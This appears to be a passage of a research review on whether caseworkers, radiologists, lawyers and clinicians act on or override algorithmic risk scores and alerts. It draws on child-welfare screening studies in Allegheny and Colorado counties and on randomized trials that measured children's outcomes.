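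Duke's red cards were wrong about as often, yet the nurses there phoned doctors about them because phoning was their job. False alarms may lead people to ignore a tool mainly where they are free to ignore it, though staff who aren't free to do so sometimes find a way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them, and that staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled alarms or avoided using them.

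### A sentence predictor that lawyers left alone

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, are a natural test of the idea that people ignore explanations for lack of time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes overwhelming caseloads in many American states, but the 14 practitioners interviewed for it named cost, office norms, confidentiality and tool quality as barriers to using AI.

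In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But the lawyers used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing as planned.

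The researchers then used extensive interviews, a prediction quiz and the usage results to work out what had gone wrong. They found that lawyers needed a lot of convincing to use any new technology, because they were used to working in a certain way and doubted it would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had about the case, even though it was still more accurate than their intuition. The design also raised difficult ethical questions, which could discourage people from using it.

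Lack of time may partly explain the first of these reasons, since changing a routine takes hours that a busy lawyer doesn't have. But the other reasons would remain even with a lighter caseload. A lawyer who thinks the software has missed the most important fact about her client won't consult it even when she has time. The gap between what people wanted and what they used also appeared a step earlier for the lawyers than for Colorado's screeners, because the lawyers didn't open the software and so couldn't read the reasons for its predictions.

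Pennsylvania spent a decade developing a sentencing risk tool to satisfy a 2010 law, but its own sentencing commission found that the tool had no impact on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored the tool because they did not find it helpful, and that problems with how information reached them played a part. Longer hearings would have done little to make the judges use it.

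### Telling the causes apart

Most of these studies measured whether people acted on an alert or opened a tool, which only indirectly shows whether they would read its explanations. Lack of time seems to contribute, but it is seldom the only cause. Screening teams in Douglas County, Colorado, for example, had minutes for each case and still discussed only the score. Lack of time probably matters most when an explanation is useful but slow to act on, as in Nairobi.

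Irrelevance is the reason with the broadest support, including the repeated reminders in New York and the Pennsylvania judges. False alarms fit the Copenhagen case well, but they can't explain why Penda's officers disregarded advice that experts mostly endorsed. The lack of any penalty fits Penda's first month, before managers began coaching officers about the alerts they left unresolved, and it may also fit the public defenders.

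The case that early visible errors make people give up on a tool is weaker, though this may well happen. Penda's officers chose to rate about one response in eight, and they gave a thumbs-down to about 13 percent of the ones they rated in the first two weeks, compared with 4 to 7 percent later. They ended up using the tool's advice more, so a bad start did not put most of them off permanently. But they also had coaches to persuade them to return to it, which many workplaces would not provide.

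The causes predict different things, so a county or hospital with good logs could separate them:

| Suspected cause | What should raise use if the cause is real |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | A quiet hour, for the same worker with similar cases |
| Irrelevance | Reasons that bear on the decision, even in a busy hour |
| False alarms | A more precise model, with the same display and workload |
| Early visible errors | Starting the job after engineers have fixed the errors |
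| No penalty for ignoring | A manager who starts checking, with no change to the tool |

Quiet and busy hours may differ in more than workload. A night shift may be quiet, but it also brings different patients and often different staff. Comparing each worker with herself controls for differences between staff, but not between patients, and a case that arrives at three in the morning may be unusual enough to make anyone look for reasons. It would be better to study unplanned staff shortages, such as when a colleague is sick, because they lengthen the queue without changing the kind of case in it.

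Penda's yellow alerts would suit a test of whether people ignore explanations for lack of time, because officers choose whether to open them. If the same officer opens the alerts twice as often when three patients are waiting as when ten are, lack of time is a large part of the reason she ignores them. If she ignores them just as often when the waiting room is empty, hiring more officers will not get the explanations read.

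## When workers reject a score, what are their reasons?

People who look at a score and reject it can usually say why. Suppose a supervisor in Allegheny County screens out a report with a score of 19 and writes that the father, whose record raised the score, is in jail and never sees the child. The supervisor may have discounted the score because the screener learned this on the phone and the model didn't have it. But the supervisor could also have decided to close the report before looking at the score, then searched for something wrong with it and written the same reason.

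A supervisor who knows about the jail term could use an explanation display's list of factors to check whether the father's record raised the score, while a supervisor defending a decision already made would probably use the list to find more objections. Researchers have closely observed such disagreements in two child-welfare agencies and a hospital.

### What Allegheny's workers knew about the families

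Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that the decision to override depended mainly on the details of the allegation, who made it, and why.

In one of these accounts, a screener described a case where the score seemed high mainly because the data wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with his child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. Workers evidently also use outside information to screen reports in. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had raised concerns about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and staff screened the report in.

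Screeners also considered callers' motives. During the observations, a few screeners handled reports they thought scored high only because people kept reporting the same family. After talking to those involved, they concluded that parents in a dispute were reporting each other, or that a caller had misunderstood another culture. The model gives earlier reports a positive weight, so repeated calls can raise a score regardless of why people made them.

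*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) had already suggested from the county's records that workers caught mistaken scores by checking them against information the model lacked. The observations fit that suggestion, but a jail term is a stronger reason to reject a score than suspected retaliation, because it can be verified and bears directly on the data behind the score. Retaliation is a guess about motive, and a screener who wanted to close the report would have a reason to make it. Parents in a bitter dispute sometimes report real harm.

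The researchers also watched a screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the record had been clean for a decade and the parent seemed to have "started a new life". The screener relied partly on outside information, but also gave less weight to something already on file. Whether that was wise depends on how well old convictions predict harm, and it isn't obvious that a screener can judge this better than a statistical model.

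### Guessing how the score works

The county told workers little about the model, to prevent gaming. Workers remembered some training from years earlier on how to run the tool and view the score, but they had to work out the rest for themselves.

After researching a family, screeners made a game of guessing the score before they ran the tool. As one put it, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Workers might also run the score without a relative, then add the relative back and run it again to see how much difference that person's history made. They could make only small changes, because the tool reads the saved report and larger changes would have made the report inaccurate.

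The guesses were often good, and workers used them to judge whether a score was too high or too low for a particular family. Kawakami and colleagues compared four common beliefs with the published description of the model:

| What workers thought raised the score | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports | Raised the score |
| More contact with public services | Used some criminal justice and behavioural health records, but no welfare records after November 2018 |
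| More people on the report | Raised the score for more parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but lowered it for more children |
| Younger alleged victims | Raised the score |

Some of the mistakes could affect an override. One supervisor said that public assistance contributed to high scores, although the model had stopped using welfare records. A supervisor who screened out a report for that reason might still have judged the child's risk correctly, despite misunderstanding the score. A screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case, ran the tool again and saw the score rise.

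Experimenting with the tool could also mislead workers. One supervisor ran it several times on what looked like the same inputs and saw the score fall from 14 to 7. The cause may have been a fault or a change in the underlying records, but the supervisor had no way to find out. Such experiences led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

A list of factors would have immediately corrected the belief about public assistance. That specific error is a better argument for showing reasons than workers' general wish for more information. Keeping the factors secret may not have prevented gaming either. One participant tried not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if that seemed likely to raise the score unfairly.

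### Reasons that have little to do with the family

Allegheny County DHS (2024) states that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to treat the score as one part of a judgment about risk, but workers felt less free. They knew of monthly meetings where the county's analysts discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. They knew of no official limit on overrides, but sensed that in some months they had crossed an unspoken one. Some said they occasionally went along with the tool against their own judgment, and one explained, "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

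Overriding a score also required a written justification, which workers found tedious. Those who used the justification to report a suspected error felt that the replies only explained why the score was right, and some gave up. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they no longer expected anyone to listen. A falling override rate in such an office would not necessarily mean that the scores had become more convincing.

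Investigators also put pressure on supervisors. They complained to one supervisor about having to visit families whose reports staff had screened in only because of the protocol. The supervisor found this hard to explain to them because investigators never see the score. The researchers watched this supervisor screen out a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening investigators. This reason doesn't depend on special knowledge of the family or a flaw in the score, and few people would want to write it on a form.

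Some workers objected to what the tool predicts. One screener argued that the agency's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. A supervisor described teenagers who scored high because of their families' records, although the only allegation was that they were missing school. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) argues that the predictions of a similar tool in a western American county do not fully match the legal standard for screening, because the model does not use the facts in the current report. A worker can therefore accept that a high score is accurate and still have a good reason to close the report, even after seeing the factors behind the score.

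Workers may also be mistaken about their reasons for rejecting a score, since they can misjudge whether a score influenced them. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score. The screener said, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low to trigger the protocol.

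### 207 reports in Douglas County

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed 41 usable recordings of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, from soon after the county introduced its tool. The recordings covered 207 reports and captured what caseworkers said to one another when the score appeared. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not.

The tool predicts the same outcome as Allegheny's, on the same scale. All the caseworkers had attended a three-hour training session, where they were told that the score was based on past child-welfare referrals and public-benefit records, did not reflect the current report and did not require them to do anything. Some admitted in the meetings that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't understand what the scores meant.

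Teams spent between 1 and 40 minutes on a report, with an average of 12.15. They took about three minutes to look up the family's history, four and a half to go through the report, and just under three to discuss what to do. Teams with access to the score were supposed to open it only after this discussion. Most had reached a view by then, so they saw the score as supporting or challenging that view.

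Caseworkers moved on when the score supported them. They said that a low score on a report they wanted to close "makes sense" or "is nice". Wildeman and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's view.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8, which did not help them decide. A caseworker on another report called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. Another caseworker called such scores "useless". Allegheny's workers were similarly frustrated by scores between about 10 and 14, and generally disregarded them.

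The Douglas County screen offered some help with this. A chart next to the score showed the predicted percentage of children removed from home at each point on the scale. The percentage was below 5 for scores under 9, and 35 for a score of 20. A team could have agreed on what percentage justified a visit and checked whether a score of 12 reached it. But caseworkers didn't discuss the percentages in any of the transcripts. The score, displayed in large type, may have drawn all their attention. They may also have noticed that the percentages differed little in the middle of the scale, which would have been a good reason to ignore the chart.

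### Explaining away a surprising score

Caseworkers discussed the score most when it surprised them. They often had a number in mind beforehand, and they expected a long family history to produce a high score. Like Allegheny's screeners, they sometimes guessed aloud. In one exchange the guesses were 8 and 15, and a caseworker stuck with 8 after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad".

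Caseworkers often argued that the tool relied too heavily on the past. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems were over and the agency had already investigated them. Another report had a low score, but the family's troubles were recent and seemed to have begun with a divorce. A caseworker said the tool could not "catch" such recent events.

Workers also suspected the tool of giving particular risk factors the wrong weight. One report alleged alcohol abuse by parents who had been sober for two weeks, and the team thought the alcohol explained the high score. On two occasions, caseworkers agreed that a child's death in the family should produce a high score, and one said that if it didn't, the tool had a problem.

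Workers also objected to scores because of the family's circumstances. In four cases, teams justified screening out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another case, the team thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying with a step-parent. In a case of suspected neglect, one caseworker called a score of 19 inflated, saying that the boy "gets soap to wash himself, even if it's small pieces".

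Some of the objections about context are the best evidence that workers knew relevant facts the model did not have, such as who the child was living with and whether a counsellor was already involved. The remark about soap looks more like a defence of the decision, because it presents a worrying detail from the report as reassuring. The objection about alcohol was a guess, since the caseworkers did not know how the model weighed anything.

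Caseworkers also repeatedly assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this model did not use them. In the divorce case, the caseworker was right that recent events were missing, but also thought the score was low because the only history was a drunk-driving charge, which the model could not have counted.

Wildeman and colleagues found only two decisions that changed after a team saw a high score. In the first, the team had decided to close a report that alleged physical abuse but lacked important information. After the team saw a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. In the second, the team had decided to close a report alleging sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable closing it, and the team messaged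 the colleagues handling the open case to propose a joint investigation. Both teams returned to doubts that the report had already given them grounds for, and neither needed to know why the score was high.

### What the regression can show

Wildeman and colleagues reasoned that if caseworkers kept their original decisions and explained away the scores, the scores and decisions should not be clearly associated. They tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of screening in a report change with each extra point in the score. They found no significant association (coefficient = -0.02, p = 0.72) and took this as confirmation.

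The regression is weak confirmation. Its coefficient of -0.02 means that each extra point lowers the odds of screening in by about 2 percent, but the standard error is 0.04. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, the 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from odds about 85 percent lower to odds about three times as high. With 207 reports or fewer, the researchers could easily have missed a sizeable association.

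A more precise estimate would still not measure the score's influence. Only some teams saw scores, and it is unclear from the article whether the regression excluded the others. Even if it had found that teams screened in more of the high-scoring reports, they might have done so without seeing a score, because their decisions and the model's scores were based on the same family history. For the same reason, the lack of any association is slightly surprising. If it is real, it suggests that caseworkers were assessing something other than what the model predicted, as Allegheny's workers said of their own tool. That would explain why caseworkers disagreed with the scores, but it would not show whether their objections were sincere.

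To measure a score's influence, researchers have to compare similar reports with and without access to the score, as the larger trial in Douglas County did. According to Wildeman and colleagues, caseworkers with access were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The count of two changed decisions fits a small effect of this kind. However, a decision could change only if a team saw a score that disagreed with it, and the article gives no figure for how often that happened. Two changes out of eight such cases would suggest a much stronger influence than two out of eighty.

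Other agencies got different results. Haim and Vaithianathan used about 130,000 observations from a county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. Access to the score made teams less likely to screen in low-risk reports and had no effect on higher-risk ones, and the effect of access shrank over time. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report almost the opposite from a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received the score increased services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest.

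When workers saw the score may explain part of the contrast. Supervisors in Northampton County got it with the case records, while the Douglas County teams opened it after reaching a view that they then had to defend or give up. This is only a guess, because the counties also differed in who was deciding and what they were deciding about. An agency could test this by having some teams open the score before their discussion.

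### Radiologists and unexplained results

Doctors who disagree with an AI tool can often go back to the evidence. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how 40 radiologists did this at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers observed three departments for more than 500 hours over ten months and documented over 1,000 diagnoses.

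As in Douglas County, the radiologists formed their own judgment and then opened the tool's result. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no reasons. In every department, the results disagreed with the radiologist more often than not, which left radiologists less certain than before. What they did next depended on the department:

| Diagnosis | Evidence | AI result | Usual response to disagreement |
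|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | A CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Circles around possible nodules | Examine the marked spot, then accept or overrule |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | Shapes over suspicious areas | Glance at the area and dismiss the mark |
| Bone age | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook | An age in years and months | Look at the same X-ray again and keep the first estimate |

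A lung radiologist could check a circle drawn by the tool by zooming in, scrolling through the slices above and below it, changing the contrast and comparing the spot with earlier scans. One radiologist was puzzled by three marks on areas he had not flagged himself. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another checked two marks and recognised them as normal pieces of bone, which can look like nodules. Radiologists thought the extra time was worthwhile because the tool sometimes found nodules they had missed. When the tool went down one afternoon, a radiologist put a case aside, hoping to get its result, then reluctantly finished without it.

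Breast radiologists often saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Their tool also marked specific spots, but after years of seeing it mark harmless tissue, most of them thought checking the marks was a waste of time. "I blow so many things off," one said. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, because they would not cancel a biopsy based on an unexplained result. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but Lebovitz and colleagues point out that nobody could know without following the patient for longer.

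Radiologists assessing bone age welcomed their tool at first, since comparing X-rays with a textbook's standard pictures seemed an ideal job for a computer. But the textbook goes up in steps of one year, and they could not understand how the tool arrived at an age such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist estimated that a boy's bones were between 8 and 9 years old, while the tool put them closer to 10. To find out why, she looked at the X-ray and the textbook again, and decided that the tool was overestimating.

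Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to question a tool's results properly when the tool reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when their other equipment lets them investigate. Their findings fit this explanation. The lung radiologists feared missing nodules and had scans they could explore, the breast radiologists had almost no time, and the bone-age radiologists had a single flat image. But the departments differed in all these respects at once, and the lung radiologists were also under heavy time pressure, so we can't tell from the study which factor mattered most.

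*Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on the ethics of medical AI, argues that doctors should be able to understand how a model reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgment. The lung radiologists could make that decision without being given reasons, because a circle on the scan showed them where to look. Reasons might have helped most with bone age, where doctors had little else to check. A method already existed for highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most affected the bone-age algorithm's result, but the hospital had not installed it.

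### Telling knowledge from rationalisation

The lung radiologists often found their reasons for rejecting a mark after they had seen it. Such a reason can still be a good one if the person looking for it was open to agreeing with the tool. The radiologist who rejected one mark and accepted two was clearly open to agreeing. Douglas County's caseworkers mostly looked for faults in the score and seldom reconsidered their own decision.

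Their situation was closest to that of the bone-age radiologists, because they had one number for a whole family, no indication of where to look, and only the same file to reread. Allegheny's screeners could phone the caller back, which may be why their objections more often included new facts. But Allegheny's workers also chose many of the examples themselves, and people tend to remember the times they were right and the computer was wrong.

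Douglas County workers readily accepted scores that agreed with them, which is probably the best evidence that they were rationalising when they rejected others. Their readiness is partly sensible, since checking a score that supports the decision will rarely change anything. Lung radiologists also moved on quickly when the tool agreed with them, and one said that an empty result put "a big smile on my face". But if a low score means little for a family with no history, it means just as little when the team wants to close the report. A caseworker who raises this objection only against unwelcome scores is using it to defend a decision, even if the objection is true.

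*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced hotline screeners followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. This may be because senior workers know more about families or because they are more attached to their own way of deciding.

Researchers could get better evidence from the Douglas County recordings, which show what each team said before it opened the score. They could count how many objections rested on facts that the team had already treated as important. An agency could also recalculate the score without the disputed item. If the score is still 19 with the jailed father left out, his record was not the reason for it, even if the supervisor believed it was.

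An experiment with old reports would show more, and agencies could run it as a training exercise without risk to any family. Some workers would see a report with a score of 3, and others would see the same report with a score of 19. If only those who saw the 19 complained that the tool ignored the family's circumstances, they would be choosing their objections to suit their decision. The experimenters could also remove the father's jail term from half the reports. If workers rejected the high score just as often without the jail term, they could not have been relying on it.

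Grimon and Mills came close to answering this question in a field trial in another Colorado county. They compared the notes of teams that could consult a score with those of teams that could not. Access seemed to shift discussion towards information the model lacked, such as family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. Children also did better when teams had access, which is easier to explain if the score prompted teams to look for information that mattered than if they were looking for excuses to reject it. The notes alone might look similar in either case.

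## Do overrides make decisions better?

After Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a software fault caused it to show screeners some wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned a zero when the true figure was higher, so the tool could score a family with three earlier reports as if it had none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Researchers could not ethically show wrong scores to people deciding about real children, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see whether workers override a tool when its scores are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores screeners saw for 11,802 reports with scores recalculated later.

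At the time, the county called its high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still approve closing the report. Staff screened in 66 percent of all reports with this label and 57 percent of those labelled in error. The 66 percent includes the errors, so the rate for correctly labelled reports must have been higher. Staff therefore overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones, but they still investigated more than half of the families labelled in error.

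The contrast was sharper when scores were too low than when they were too high. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When scores were too high, staff screened in noticeably fewer reports only at the top of the scale.

### What the corrected score can't settle

A worker who disagreed with a wrong score was not necessarily right. The corrected score estimated the chance of a later removal or another report, but a screener also has to consider what the caller said and whether somebody visited the family last week. Closing a report with a corrected score of 19 may therefore be a good decision. The recalculation also included changes made to the records after the call, such as a different alleged perpetrator, so part of the gap between the two scores was due to hindsight.

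Workers could also have produced these figures without noticing a mistake. They could see the family's records in the county's data system, where the information was correct. Someone who relied on those records and gave the score little thought would have made the same decisions.

Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, staff screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterwards. If the displayed score made so little difference, something else about the new procedure may have contributed to the increase. Perhaps having to run the tool made screeners go through the records more thoroughly. The county had no way to check how thoroughly they did this before 2016, and the study did not test this explanation.

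Investigators never see the score, so the outcomes of their cases give some independent support for the workers' decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of the cases where that score was lower than it should have been, and in 15 percent of the others. But nobody investigated the families that staff screened out, so these figures can't show how many overrides left a child in danger.

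The screen gave no reasons for its scores, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that reasons could have helped or hurt. A list of reasons that included "earlier reports: 0" would have looked absurd to a screener who had just read three of them, and somebody might have found the fault within days. But a neat list could also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records, and they would then have missed the same errors the software did.

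These screeners had also learned the job without a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. Newer staff may not do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that newer hotline workers followed the scores more closely. It also found that senior workers were far more likely to screen reports in, even after allowing for the score and other features of the case. Some of the experienced workers' departures from the score may therefore reflect caution more than skill at spotting errors.

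### Black and white families in Allegheny County

Overrides can also change which families an agency investigates. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared Allegheny's actual decisions with those the tool would have made by itself. The county then sent them better data, which identified individual children more reliably and marked families who already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated every calculation:

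| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The original paper had put the first two gaps at 20 and 9 points, so the main finding still held. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of more children overall, about 58 percent, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Under the tool alone, a Black child would have been 36 percent more likely than a white child to face an investigation, compared with 16 percent when workers decided.

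Judged by the outcomes it was built to predict, the tool alone first appeared 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate, and they doubt that the comparison is fair to workers, who are not trying to predict those outcomes.

In the GroupLens blog post *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, one of the researchers describes showing these results to the county's workers, who were not surprised. They thought the tool gave too high a score to families with long histories with public agencies, which Black families more often have. A few said they consciously tried to reduce racial disparities, but most saw the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at each family's circumstances. They used a criminal record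 to understand the present situation and did not automatically count it against the parents.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the tool was not designed to work without people. They compared decisions on 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Most of the change came in high-scoring reports, where the default to investigate usually applied.

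These findings are compatible. Workers with the tool treated Black and white families more alike than the tool alone would have, and more alike than workers had without it. The improvement over workers without the tool seems to come more from the default than from overrides. The glitch study found that staff investigated more high-scoring families of both races after 2016, with a slightly sharper rise for white children. The default may have led staff to visit some white families whose reports they would once have closed.

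The size of that improvement is less certain. In the table, the gap narrowed only slightly after the tool was introduced, from 7.8 points to 7.1. But those figures are for children rather than reports, cover a shorter period and are not adjusted for changes in the kinds of report the county received.

An agency could narrow the gap by making more mistakes about white families, so Rittenhouse and colleagues checked the decisions against later removals. By that measure, staff made fewer needless investigations and missed fewer serious cases among both Black and white children. But removal depends partly on the agency's own judgment, and a family that staff never investigate is unlikely to lose a child. Hospital records would be a more independent check.

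### The trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills had such records for their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The first time a family came up, a computer randomly assigned it to the group whose scores the team could see or the group whose scores were hidden. The family stayed in that group if somebody reported it again. Without that rule, families with repeated reports would have had more chances to enter the group with visible scores, making the two groups harder to compare.

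After a team heard the allegation, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the scores and read them out. The screen showed a score for each child and gave the most prominence to the highest. A small chart gave the chance of removal at each score, from under 0.5 percent at 1 to 48 percent at 20, but teams appear to have discussed only the scores.

The screen showed no reasons for individual scores, but workers knew what the model predicted, that it relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, and that it did not use the current allegation. Their training included examples where a high score should not lead to an investigation.

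The researchers tracked the children in statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial. Their harm index gave equal weight to six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, visits linked to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that proper care might have prevented. The index was measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely children's results vary.

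Children whose teams could see the score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to about 13 per 100 children, though this result was less certain (p = 0.068). All six kinds of visit became less common.

Teams did not always look at the score, so the figure of 0.05 understates what happened when they did. Their notes recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Suppose the score had an effect *x* when a team looked at it and none when nobody did. The average effect across all the cases with access is then:

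0.73 × *x* + 0.27 × 0 = 0.05

Dividing 0.05 by 0.73 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for cases where the team used the tool. If teams sometimes looked at the score without writing it down, the true figure is smaller: with use at 90 percent, it would be about 0.056. For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so 0.07 is about 15 percent of that difference.

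The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combined them, though most other ways of combining them gave similar results. A simple count of distinct visits fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100). The most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children with extreme levels of harm, came from an analysis they had not registered.

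Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments. It also made a coding error in the assignment, which the researchers corrected for in their analysis. The hospital records came from a separate source, so the developers' involvement is less likely to have shaped the main result.

### Better decisions without following the score

The Colorado tool attached no default decision to any score, so teams had no recommendation to override. They could still depart from the score by closing a high-scoring report or investigating a low-scoring one, and they did so freely. Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they could see the score. They were only slightly more likely to investigate a high-scoring family than a low-scoring one, and seeing the score changed this very little.

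Outcomes can still improve if teams choose better among families with similar scores. Suppose two families score 18. An investigator visited the first last month and found nothing new, while a violent partner has just moved in with the second. A team without the score might spend its time piecing together the first family's long history and decide to investigate that family. A team with the score already has a summary of that history, so it asks what has changed and investigates the second family instead. Either team investigates a family that scored 18, but investigating the second family protects a child.

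Grimon and Mills found several signs of this kind of improvement. Among children whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had access to the score, though this difference was only borderline significant. The county had not investigated either group of families, so the most likely reason is that teams with the score closed reports about safer children. When teams did send an investigator, the investigator found an injury on about 11 percent of children if the team had the score and 6 percent if it did not. Investigators did not know the scores, so it is unlikely that they looked harder in high-scoring homes.

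The trial's most direct evidence about overrides comes from children who scored 20 but whose families the teams chose not to investigate. These children's harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could (p = 0.070 for the difference). So when teams saw a 20 and closed the report anyway, the children mostly turned out to be reasonably safe. If that finding holds up in a larger trial, forcing teams to investigate every child who scores 20 would add many visits and prevent little further harm.

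A high score also doesn't mean that another investigation will help. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been through one in the previous year. The model estimated how likely a removal was, while the team had to decide whether an investigation would help and whether the law allowed one.

The benefits came almost entirely from complicated reports. The harm index fell when the team's notes expressed uncertainty, when discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or when the child had recently been to hospital for a reason that can indicate maltreatment, and it hardly changed otherwise. When teams could see the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". This fits the idea that the score saved teams some work on the family's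 history and left them more attention for the current allegation.

However, the exact number may not have mattered much. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score reminded teams to take the family's history seriously. Opening the software was not enough to help children, because teams in both groups tried to look up a score, and children did no better when a technical problem kept the score from appearing. Testing whether the exact number matters would require showing some teams less precise scores, which would be hard to justify with real families.

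The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the tool, this rule would have done no better than teams using the score, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. But nobody tried the rule, and the difference in harm between the rule and the teams was not statistically clear.

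### Smaller effects in other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan found much less change in a large western county that began using a similar tool in December 2021. Only morning teams had access to the score. According to the paper, access reduced investigations of low-risk reports and shifted some families to a less intrusive kind of investigation. These effects were small and faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time.

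The full dataset has about 130,000 observations, but the main regressions use only 6,845 or about 22,800, so the study is less precise than the headline figure suggests. The results also depend on the method. Among low-risk reports, the estimated fall in screening in is about nine percentage points when the regression is based on whether teams used the score, and about four when it is based on whether the score was available.

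A bigger problem is that morning and afternoon teams differed in other ways. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk was the same. To separate the tool's effect from that difference, the researchers needed to know how the two sessions had compared beforehand, but the county's records did not reliably show which reports had gone to which session. The paper describes its method as a comparison of changes over time between the sessions, but its list of limitations calls such a design "impossible to implement".

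Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman wrote an American Economic Association conference paper on Douglas County's randomized trial. According to Grimon and Mills's summary, access to the tool slightly shortened team discussions and changed investigation rates somewhat. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The trial randomized access by team and day, so a family reported twice could end up in both groups.

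| Study | County | What decided access to the score | Developers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Large Colorado county, unnamed | Chance, for each household | Built the tool and supplied the random assignments |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Large western county, unnamed | Morning or afternoon session | Built the tool; one of two authors |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Douglas County, Colorado | Chance, for each team and day | Built the tool |

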